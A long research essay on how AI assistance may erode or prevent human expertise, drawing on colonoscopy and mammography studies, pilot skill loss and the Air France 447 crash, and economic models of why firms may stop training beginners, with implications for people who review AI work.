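AI for colonoscopy leaves trainees with more to do than the surgical robot did. They still steer the camera and see everything on the screen, and the AI's boxes might teach them what to look for. Some evidence suggests that they do better while the AI is on. *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with six trainees and 231 patients, in which an expert also examined each patient to find what the trainee had overlooked. Trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it, although the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma did not differ significantly.

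A trainee who misses fewer adenomas while using AI has not necessarily learned anything. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* is a meta-analysis of trials with trainees and less experienced doctors, but it too compares how much doctors find with and without AI. It doesn't measure how well they do on their own after months of using it.

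Only one of these studies followed trainees into independent practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six Polish doctors, three trained with AI and three without. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and flat, easily overlooked growths in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%.

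That is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, and the AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer over it, although the times were missing for 38% of the procedures. But the six doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. The study also compares only three doctors with three others, so the difference is less precise than the 6,000 patients make it look. Orzeszko and colleagues mention research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one naturally attentive doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap.

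The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found growths of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. The improvement with AI remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The apparent improvement afterwards disappeared when they adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average even if no doctor had improved. The result is also imprecise because three of the seven doctors did so few procedures.

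Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI neither improved nor harmed these doctors' unaided skill. But the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and people early in their careers might have improved in that time without AI. The trial had no group of trainees who went without AI throughout, so it can't show whether the seven learned less than they otherwise would have. Some research cited in the paper suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, in which case the seven may have had little left to learn.

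Doctors who teach are unsure how AI will affect trainees. An editorial on the veterans' study warned that AI might become a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until they have to work without it, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The editorial asks whether trainees should have AI at all, and at what stage. The little evidence so far on colonoscopy gives no sign that AI stops trainees from learning, and one small study suggests that it helps.

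### Misled within a single session

Automation bias can appear within minutes, whereas the skills discussed so far are built up or lost over months. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and place each in one of the standard categories for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

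When the AI suggested the right category, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80% of the time. When it suggested the wrong one, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and the most experienced 46%. Deskilling can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the radiologists read only 50 mammograms each, too few to lose their skills.

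Experience protected radiologists somewhat, so if fewer people become very experienced, more of AI's mistakes will get past the person checking, even if automation bias itself gets no worse. But the most experienced radiologists still went along with, or were at least thrown off by, more than half of the wrong suggestions, so training more experts would not be enough to solve the problem.

Automation bias may also lead to never-skilling. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov describe an eye-tracking experiment on endoscopists by Troya and colleagues. With AI, the endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen, and they more often mistook normal bowel lining for a growth. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that the doctors were waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching. An expert can go back to searching after a day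 of this, but a trainee who relies on the markings from the start may never learn to search as good endoscopists do.

### Judging what the AI has marked

An endoscopist both steers the camera and judges what the image shows, and the two skills are hard to separate. AI can only mark a growth that appears on the screen, and Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems don't warn doctors when they have missed part of the bowel or are pulling the camera back too fast. To know whether to trust a clean result, a doctor has to know where the camera hasn't been, and doctors learn to keep track of that by steering it.

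The detection rate measures only whether doctors find growths. An overseer of the AI also has to reject its false alarms, and doctors' record on that is mixed. Half of the endoscopists who answered a survey in the veterans' study said the system raised too many false alarms, yet the hospitals with AI removed harmless tissue about as often as the others, so the doctors apparently ignored many of the boxes it drew. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the wider research, reports that doctors with AI removed 11% to 39% more growths that turned out to be harmless. Most of the doctors in the veterans' study had presumably learned to recognise an adenoma before the devices arrived in 2022 and 2023. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, wonders whether the next generation will learn "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps".

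A loss of skill will be difficult to detect from the usual records. Henry and East suggest that the adenoma detection rate predicts who will get cancer because it reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel. AI can raise the rate by pointing out small growths that were already on the screen, without making the doctor any more careful. A hospital that measures its doctors only with the AI on could therefore record a rise of four points, as the veterans' hospitals did, while the doctors' ability to find adenomas without it was getting worse.

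## What happened to pilots' skills when cockpits were automated?

Pilots are easier to test without automation than endoscopists are without AI. Researchers have to find colonoscopies in which the AI was switched off, but pilots already train in simulators where an instructor can turn the automation off. On a modern airliner, a flight computer follows the planned route, an autopilot moves the controls, and an alerting system reports faults. The crew programs these systems, watches them and takes over when they fail.

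In 1971, before most cockpit automation existed, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking that goes with flying, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and noticing that something was wrong.

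### Hands and heads

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave most of the flying to automation. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight computer.

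The pilots had retained their manual flying skills fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when they flew without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows the pilot where to steer). They missed 8% with the autopilot on, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 16 said they practised flying without the autopilot or flight director at least sometimes.

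Pilots missed more assigned speeds with partial automation than when flying by hand without it. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speeds if they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with two of 32 without those aids. Casner and colleagues had seen hints of a similar problem during the arrival. They suspected that the cause was the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of how it behaves without the autopilot.

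Next, the 16 pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how the equipment worked. But they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

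The researchers also secretly disabled the alerting system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. Seven pilots said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training. Those seven did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

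Reviewing AI's work is much more like navigating and diagnosing faults than steering, so the pilots' weaker results are the relevant ones for overseers. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and the researchers suspect that some pilots had stopped following the flight computer's work. If so, overseers might keep their skills by working through the problem alongside the AI. But a correlation among 16 people can't show that this works, because pilots who concentrate well may simply be better both at following the computer and at navigating without it.

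Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, either. Their errors are consistent with lost skill, but some of the pilots may never have performed much better.

### Recent practice and total experience

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave a harder test of hand-flying to 66 Boeing 737 pilots who had just passed their annual licence check. In a simulator, they flew an approach on one engine in a crosswind, without autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Cloud then hid the runway, so they had to climb away, still on one engine. An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak.

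Pilots' total career flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, did not predict any part of their performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44 after adjusting for total hours) and made smaller corrections with the controls. Years spent on older, less automated aircraft helped a little with the controls but not with staying on course or at the right speed.

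Ebbatson calculated more than 70 measures of performance, of which about four would correlate with recent practice by chance alone. Twelve did, so the results, which Ebbatson and colleagues published in a journal in 2010, are probably not a fluke. It is less certain that practice improved performance, because pilots have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often.

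Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly avoids that problem by comparing groups of pilots whose jobs give them different amounts of practice. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, divided by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes. Long-haul crews fly, and therefore land, only a few times a month. Long-haul pilots flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, and the type of route predicted accuracy better than anything else measured. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total experience or time since flight school. The airlines had not assigned pilots to routes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

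These results seem to conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand-flying skills last, in large part because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues recorded only large deviations, such as 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while the other two studies measured how closely pilots followed the ideal path. A pilot's flying can become noticeably less precise and still stay within safe limits.

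Pilots' opinions of their own skill are unreliable. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, yet they flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence. The pilots in Ebbatson's study were less confident, and 77% thought automation had worsened their skills.

Evidence from everyday flying is less alarming. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared voluntary incident reports about unstable, hand-flown approaches and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional and advanced cockpits. But pilots decide what to report, and those in advanced cockpits may avoid flying by hand in difficult conditions.

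For AI oversight, the most useful result is that pilots' total experience predicted so little about their skill. A company that wants to know whether a senior engineer can still review code unaided would learn more by asking when she last did it than by asking how long she has worked.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, used the plane's recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

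Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. None of the cockpit's speed displays was wrong for more than about a minute. The aircraft needed only moderate corrections, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

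A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

BEA's findings point more towards never-skilling, although people often cite the accident as proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly. The co-pilots had never trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly by hand at high altitude. They had experienced stalls only in their basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the stall announced in advance. They couldn't learn on the job either, because nobody hand-flew airliners at cruising height in normal service.

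The cockpit instruments and warnings were also misleading. The pilots got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director repeatedly disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data used for the stall warning, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought it back, so the right action seemed to make things worse. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently responded by pulling up again.

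Other crews had been confused by the same failure. BEA found that in 17 similar events, crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and often doubted the stall warning. Casner and colleagues later blocked the airspeed system in their simulator, and 15 of their 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when it first went off. So pilots often misread the situation but rarely pulled up into a lasting stall. A single accident can't show how much of the difference was due to training, surprise or the individual pilots.

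BEA's criticism of the safety system applies more directly to AI oversight. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up, but they considered the risk under control, partly because crews had a procedure to follow. Crews had repeatedly failed to follow it on earlier flights, but those flights had ended safely, so nobody treated this as a problem. A company whose safety plan relies on an experienced engineer reviewing changes could make the same mistake if it never checks what happens in those reviews.

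### Regulators encourage practice

*Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004), published by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, warned that crews of highly automated aircraft were losing manual skills. In 2013, according to Gan and Gan, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in both training and ordinary flights. A joint working group of government and industry recommended much the same later that year.

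Encouraging manual flying left the decision with airlines and pilots, who had reasons to avoid it. Pilots told Ebbatson they were in a "catch 22". Switching the automation off meant more work and a greater risk of straying outside the airline's limits, but leaving it on meant losing their skills. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

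The United States does have a firm practice requirement. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, a rule still in force in 2026. Pilots can easily meet it without much hand-flying. Ebbatson's pilots averaged 25 flights a month but turned the autopilot off early on only three approaches, and some had not done so at all. The rule also does not require practice in navigation or diagnosing faults, where Casner and colleagues found the worst problems. The regulator of American nuclear plants requires more, including a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

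Since 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise recovering from a full stall in a simulator, and flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable. That year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began requiring new airline pilots to spend at least three hours in a real aeroplane learning to recover from unusual positions. In 2022, the FAA advised airlines to have a policy on when their pilots should fly by hand and to train them for it.

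A crew trained under these rules would be much better prepared for what happened to Air France 447. The rules help less with a failure that nobody has thought to put in the syllabus. BEA pointed out that trainees more or less know which failures are coming in a simulator session, so they don't experience the shock of a real one.

### How new pilots learn

Countries differ in how much flying they require before a beginner can join an airline. American co-pilots generally need 1,500 hours, with reductions for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses. Many build these hours by teaching in small aircraft. Europe and some countries elsewhere also offer a multi-crew pilot licence, which requires at least 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators. Its students train from the start to work in an airline crew.

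Ebbatson's finding that total hours didn't predict performance doesn't show whether someone with 240 hours is ready, so it doesn't support the shorter route. Every pilot in that study had already qualified, and the least experienced had 500 hours.

All 16 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had learned to fly on basic instruments early in their careers and had practiced a lot. The researchers think that is why the pilots' skill at controlling the plane by hand survived, and they warn that the result may not hold if airlines and flying schools cut back on such training. An internal Air France review that BEA cites had already found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had trained for the airlines from scratch, flew poorly.

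Programming may be approaching the same point. Today's senior engineers wrote code by hand for years, so they resemble the pilots in the 747 simulator. If their skills last, that would be weak evidence about people who used coding agents from their first week.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A plane crash can't be overlooked, but a flawed contract or research result may never come to light. Searchers took 23 months to recover Air France 447's flight recorders from the sea floor, and investigators then published what had gone wrong so that every airline could learn from it. Even in aviation, a failure is clearer afterwards than at the time, as the captain's confusion shows. But when an autopilot disconnects, the crew at least learn that they are now in charge. An AI model usually presents a wrong answer in the same way as a right one, so the overseer has to notice the failure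 before responding to it.

Realistic practice may be easier to arrange for AI overseers than for pilots. A flight simulator reproduces the controls well, but BEA doubted that it could reproduce the surprise or all the ways in which airspeed readings fail. A code reviewer can be given a real change with a known bug during an ordinary day's work. It looks like any other change, so the reviewer needn't know that it is a test. Choosing the bugs is harder, because new models may make mistakes that older ones didn't.

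The strongest reason for optimism is that flying became much safer during the decades when automation spread. Better engines, warning systems and training also contributed, so automation doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the record shows that people can lose some skill while the whole system improves.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 dangerous errors occur each year and pilots catch 90% of them, so 100 get through. Automation then prevents 900 of those errors, but pilots lose practice and catch only half of the remaining 100. Only 50 errors now get through, even though the share that pilots miss has risen from 10% to 50%.

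The same trade can turn out badly with AI because AI increases the amount of work. Suppose the number of changes grew eightfold, as the amount of code per engineer has at Anthropic, while errors per change fell by 90%. Total errors would fall from 1,000 to 800. If reviewers caught half of them, 400 would get through, up from 100 at the start. Real error rates may be better or worse, but a company can't assume that more reliable AI will make up for weaker reviewers unless it knows how much more work they have to review.

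Autopilots are also narrower and more stable than language models. Engineers design them for a defined set of tasks, and regulators certify them before airlines use them on passenger flights. Developers release new language models every few months, so an overseer's knowledge of one model's typical mistakes may soon be outdated. Developers also train language models on human ratings, whereas no one trains an autopilot on whether pilots approve of its flying.

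Pilots need a licence, a qualification for each type of aircraft and regular checks, whereas anyone can approve AI-written code if an employer allows it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them. Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. But licensing has limits, since the Air France crew held the required licences and Ebbatson's weakest pilots had passed their check that day.

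Aviation law also protects beginners, almost by accident, by requiring at least two pilots on large airliners. An airline can't save money by flying without the junior one, who takes turns at flying beside a captain who can correct mistakes. No similar rule requires a software company or a law firm to keep a beginner next to each expert.

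## Will employers keep training beginners of their own accord?

Airlines have to put a junior pilot in the cockpit, but a law firm takes on trainees only if it expects to gain from them. In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained why it might not gain. Most of what a trainee lawyer learns is just as useful to other firms. If her employer pays for her training, a rival can hire her away once she is good for a slightly higher salary.

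Professional firms have avoided this problem by giving beginners useful work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a first-year associate whose law firm bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for her contract reviews. The firm pays her less than she brings in, so it recovers the cost of teaching her before she leaves.

A hypothetical example shows how AI can change this bargain. Suppose a trainee lawyer's work is worth $120,000 a year, senior colleagues spend $40,000 worth of time teaching her, and she earns $70,000. The firm is $10,000 ahead even if she leaves at the end of the year. If AI then takes over most of the contract reviews and her work is worth only $60,000, the firm loses $50,000 a year on her. To break even, it would have to cut her salary to $20,000. If her work were worth only $30,000, she would have to pay the firm $10,000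 a year, which few people just out of law school could afford.

Economists have built several theoretical models of what might happen next. Each shows what would follow from certain assumptions, and nobody has been able to test one on a generation of workers who trained alongside AI. The models are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

### A trainee who can walk out

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, study a beginner who has no money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to stay afterwards. The employer therefore teaches her gradually, because a trainee who already knew everything would have no reason to go on working cheaply. AI changes this arrangement at both ends. It takes over the simple work, so a beginner has to know more before she is any use. It may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives her more to stay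 for. The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

This is the definition in the latest version. In an earlier abstract, Garicano and Rayo divided by what AI produces on its own, and Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the ratio that way too. In both versions, if the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

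A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A trainee works unpaid for five years. After she graduates, she produces and earns $300,000 a year. If she leaves early, she earns whatever her knowledge lets her produce. She and the firm discount the future at 20% a year, compounded continuously, so a dollar a year from now is worth about 82 cents today. At that rate, $300,000 a year starting in five years is worth the same to her as about $110,000 a year starting now ($300,000 divided by e). The firm can therefore begin by teaching her enough to produce $110,000 a year, but if it taught her any more, she would leave. As graduation gets closer, she has more to lose by leaving, so the firm can let her output grow at the same 20% rate.

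A longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. Her output grows at 20% a year and the firm discounts later output at 20% a year. These cancel out, so each year of her work is worth the same in today's money:

value of training to the firm = years of training × starting output

The best length of training is five years. Five years starting at $110,000 are worth about $550,000, compared with about $490,000 for three years starting at $165,000 and about $480,000 for eight years starting at $61,000. In general, the best length is 1 divided by the discount rate, which is 20% here. Output that grows continuously at 20% for five years multiplies by e, or about 2.7. A different discount rate would change the number of years, but the graduate would still produce e times as much as she did on her first day.

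If a novice has to produce $100,000 a year to outperform AI, the ratio is 3. The firm wants to start its trainee at $110,000, which is above that level, so training still takes five years.

If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. The firm can no longer start its trainee at an output of $110,000, because AI would do the work better. It must first bring her up to $150,000, which leaves it less to teach in exchange for her labour. Training shrinks to about three and a half years and is worth about $520,000 to the firm, only 6% less than before. The loss grows quickly as the ratio falls further. At a ratio of 1.2, training lasts 11 months and is worth about $230,000, which may no longer cover the cost of teaching.

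A firm can therefore lose from AI when the ratio is below e, but it won't always. For example, if AI had also raised a graduate's output from $200,000 to $300,000, the firm would be better off at a ratio of 2 than before AI, when the most it could have made was about $370,000.

The threshold depends on the calculation's simplifications. For instance, the calculation counts all of the trainee's output once she can beat AI, but a firm that has to choose between her and the AI gains only the difference between their outputs. The ratio would also be hard to measure. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company could track how much a highly trained person produces with AI and how much AI produces alone. That might work for billable hours, but much of an overseer's value lies in preventing errors, and prevented errors are hard to count.

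### Fewer places with the best teachers

A beginner can also lose out while keeping a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, models an economy in which each beginner works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Every project needs several beginners and some machines. There are too few beginners for every expert to run a project, so only the better experts do, and each passes on their skill to several people. Each generation is therefore more skilled than the last.

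When machines take over more of the routine work, the best experts need fewer beginners. The others still find work, but with experts who used to be too weak to compete for them. Output rises at once, because the machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can run projects. After that, skill spreads more slowly:

growth factor per generation = (beginners per expert)^θ

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of beginners per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps by 68%, but its growth per generation falls from 30% to 10%. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation, even though every beginner had a job throughout.

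Beginners in this model would pay to work for the best experts, but they can offer only their labour. No bank will lend them the money, because it could neither verify the skill they acquired nor repossess it. A beginner who is already working for nothing therefore can't offer more for the place. Ide mentions that the consultancy McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants. That fits the idea that more people want such places than can get them, though the firm is also choosing the most able.

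Some evidence suggests that it matters who teaches a beginner. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that young engineers at a Fortune 500 company got more feedback and later wrote better code if they worked in the same place as experienced ones. Another study found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research.

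AI might also let the best experts teach more people. Suppose a partner runs two projects with three beginners on each, and AI reduces the number needed to two per project. If AI also saves the partner enough time to run four projects, the partner teaches eight beginners instead of six. With three projects the number stays at six, and with two it falls to four.

Ide finds that the number of beginners is likely to fall if AI is only slightly better than they are at the routine work, since it then saves the expert little time. The number can also fall if AI is very good and supervising the remaining beginners takes up most of the expert's time. But fewer beginners per expert could mean more attention for each of them. Some routine tasks teach beginners nothing, so automating those does no harm to their training.

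Ide thinks the figures on junior hiring so far fit the pessimistic case better, but they measure the number of jobs, while the model is about who works for whom.

### Three quarters less practice

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat experience as a stock that drains away unless people keep adding to it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They are thinking of the kind of experience that people need to check AI's work, and their equation is:

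change in experience = δ × (education)^γ × (work + σ × simulation)^(1 − γ) − d × experience

Education, work and simulation are amounts of time, and work here means the routine work that AI can take over. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well an hour of simulated practice substitutes for an hour of real work. γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on theory as opposed to practice. δ sets how fast people learn, and d is the share of experience lost each period.

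In the long run, the stock settles at the level where gains equal losses:

long-run experience = (δ / d) × (education)^γ × (work + σ × simulation)^(1 − γ)

If theory and practice have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and there is no simulation, AI taking over three quarters of the routine work reduces the last term to the square root of one quarter, or one half. The long-run stock of experience therefore halves. People would have to spend four times as long in education to make up for that through education alone.

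The result depends heavily on γ, the weight given to theory. The same cut in practice leaves about a third of the original experience if γ is 0.2, and about three quarters if it is 0.8. Catalini and colleagues think γ is well below 1 for many important jobs, but they don't estimate it. The decline would also be gradual, with half of it happening in about seven years if 10% of experience were lost each year.

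The equation multiplies education by practice, so it implies that someone who never practises gains no experience, however long they study. That is too strong if practice means only producing the work, since radiologists and livestock judges learn from cases that other people supply. The equation is more plausible if working through such cases counts as simulation. But it is then unclear whether anyone will pay for the simulation, which brings in no revenue from clients.

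Catalini and colleagues expect firms to cut routine human work wherever AI costs less than the wage. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which each correction an expert makes to an AI system can become training data that helps the next system do the expert's job. Refusing to take part achieves little, because another expert will accept the money. This could discourage beginners too, since years of low pay are a worse investment if AI may be able to do the senior job by the time they get it.

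### Answers that nobody writes down

Even a firm that trains its own people well relies on knowledge that others have made public. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could erode this public knowledge. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with one patient. A good decision needs both, and people who work through a case usually learn some of both.

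The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. She benefits mainly from fixing her own program. If she also describes the problem on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, most of the benefit goes to strangers. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead, it saves her the effort, but she has nothing to post.

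If enough people do this, the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. With less to build on, people gain less from studying their own cases, so they make even less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI is accurate enough and people cut back sharply on learning, general knowledge can eventually disappear, even though everyone still receives excellent advice about their own case. Below that level of accuracy, whether general knowledge recovers or collapses can depend on how much there was initially.

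Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the collapse depends on how much people's learning effort falls as AI gets more accurate, which nobody has measured. There may be no danger of collapse if a 10% improvement in AI reduces effort by 1%, but there may be if it reduces effort by 20%. Professional standards or curiosity could keep people learning. The MIT Stone Center's summary likewise says that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode collective knowledge but not eliminate it.

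Some of the evidence fits the model. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study finding that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and published what they learned.

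AI can also add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model, knowledge that AI generates prevents a total collapse, but human effort still matters as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for it. Oversight is harder still, because a discovery helps human judges only if some of them understand it.

### Could a shortage correct itself?

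If too few people become experts, those who do should be able to charge more, and more beginners should then want to train. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. Pay rises when automation removes the simpler part of an occupation, because fewer people can do what remains, and falls when it removes the hardest part, because more people can. A beginner would therefore have more reason to train as a lawyer if AI took over proofreading than if it took over legal strategy.

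Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model how firms might recover. When AI makes staff more productive, a firm needs fewer of them and stops hiring juniors. Some years later it runs short of seniors and hires a large number of juniors to replace them. If the initial change is big enough, hiring swings back and forth before it settles down. In the long run the ratio of juniors to seniors returns to what it was, because it depends only on how fast people move through the firm:

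juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave each year / share of juniors who become seniors each year

If 20% of a firm's seniors leave each year and 10% of its juniors are promoted to replace them, the firm needs two juniors for every senior. If AI helps juniors learn twice as fast, 20% of them can be promoted each year, and one junior per senior is enough. Junior jobs could then fall by half permanently without causing a shortage of seniors. The earlier evidence from call centres, where beginners improved fastest with AI, gives this possibility some support.

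By the same formula, if AI halves the share of juniors who reach senior level, the firm needs four juniors per senior, just when it has less work for them. Friebel and colleagues consider only cases in which AI raises productivity or speeds up learning, so their optimistic result doesn't cover this case. Even if hiring recovers, people who look for their first job during the freeze become a "lost cohort", and the shortage of seniors lasts until the next cohort has learned the job.

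Some executives have noticed the danger. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because in ten years there would be nobody who had learned anything. But a company can agree with him and still hope that its competitors will do the training. Higher pay for experts rewards the person who has the skill, and an employer who has to match outside offers to keep her gains nothing from having trained her.

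Employers have a better reason to train beginners when the skill is worth more inside the firm than elsewhere. When Friebel and colleagues extend their model to firms where people promoted from within are more productive than outsiders, those firms hire seniors only from their own ranks. Code review is partly a firm-specific skill, since reviewers who know the files give deeper comments. Trainees could also agree to work for lower pay for some years after they qualify, which Kellogg Insight mentions as a costly option. This requires a binding promise that the beginners in Garicano and Rayo's model cannot make.

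AI could also create new work for beginners. Ide points out that the spreadsheet took over clerks' arithmetic but also created tasks for junior analysts, such as checking complicated formulas. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model where experienced managers use AI to develop new products, which bring new tasks for juniors to learn from.

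If people in this model can learn enough on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the good state, juniors have plenty to do and become skilled managers, who create more work for the next juniors. Cheaper AI strengthens this cycle. In the bad state, firms automate most junior work, so few people learn enough to create anything new, and cheaper AI makes matters worse. Afrouzi and colleagues call the extreme case, in which nobody learns on the job, a "human-capital trap". Firms make about the same profit in either state, so they would see little sign in their accounts that they were in the bad one. No single firm is big enough to move the economy out of the bad state.

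Employers sound fairly optimistic about hiring beginners. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior recruitment staff, reported in McKinsey Quarterly, those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from, so employers could hire more beginners and still teach them less.

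### Which assumptions matter most?

The fall in junior hiring since 2022 could be the temporary freeze that Friebel and colleagues describe or the beginning of Afrouzi and colleagues' trap. AI may not be the main cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that the apparent effect of AI on job adverts for beginners shrinks sharply, often to something indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis accounts for remote work. If junior hiring recovered as experts' pay rose, that would be good evidence that the market is correcting itself. If experts' pay rose for years and junior hiring stayed low, something like Becker's problem would be the more likely explanation.

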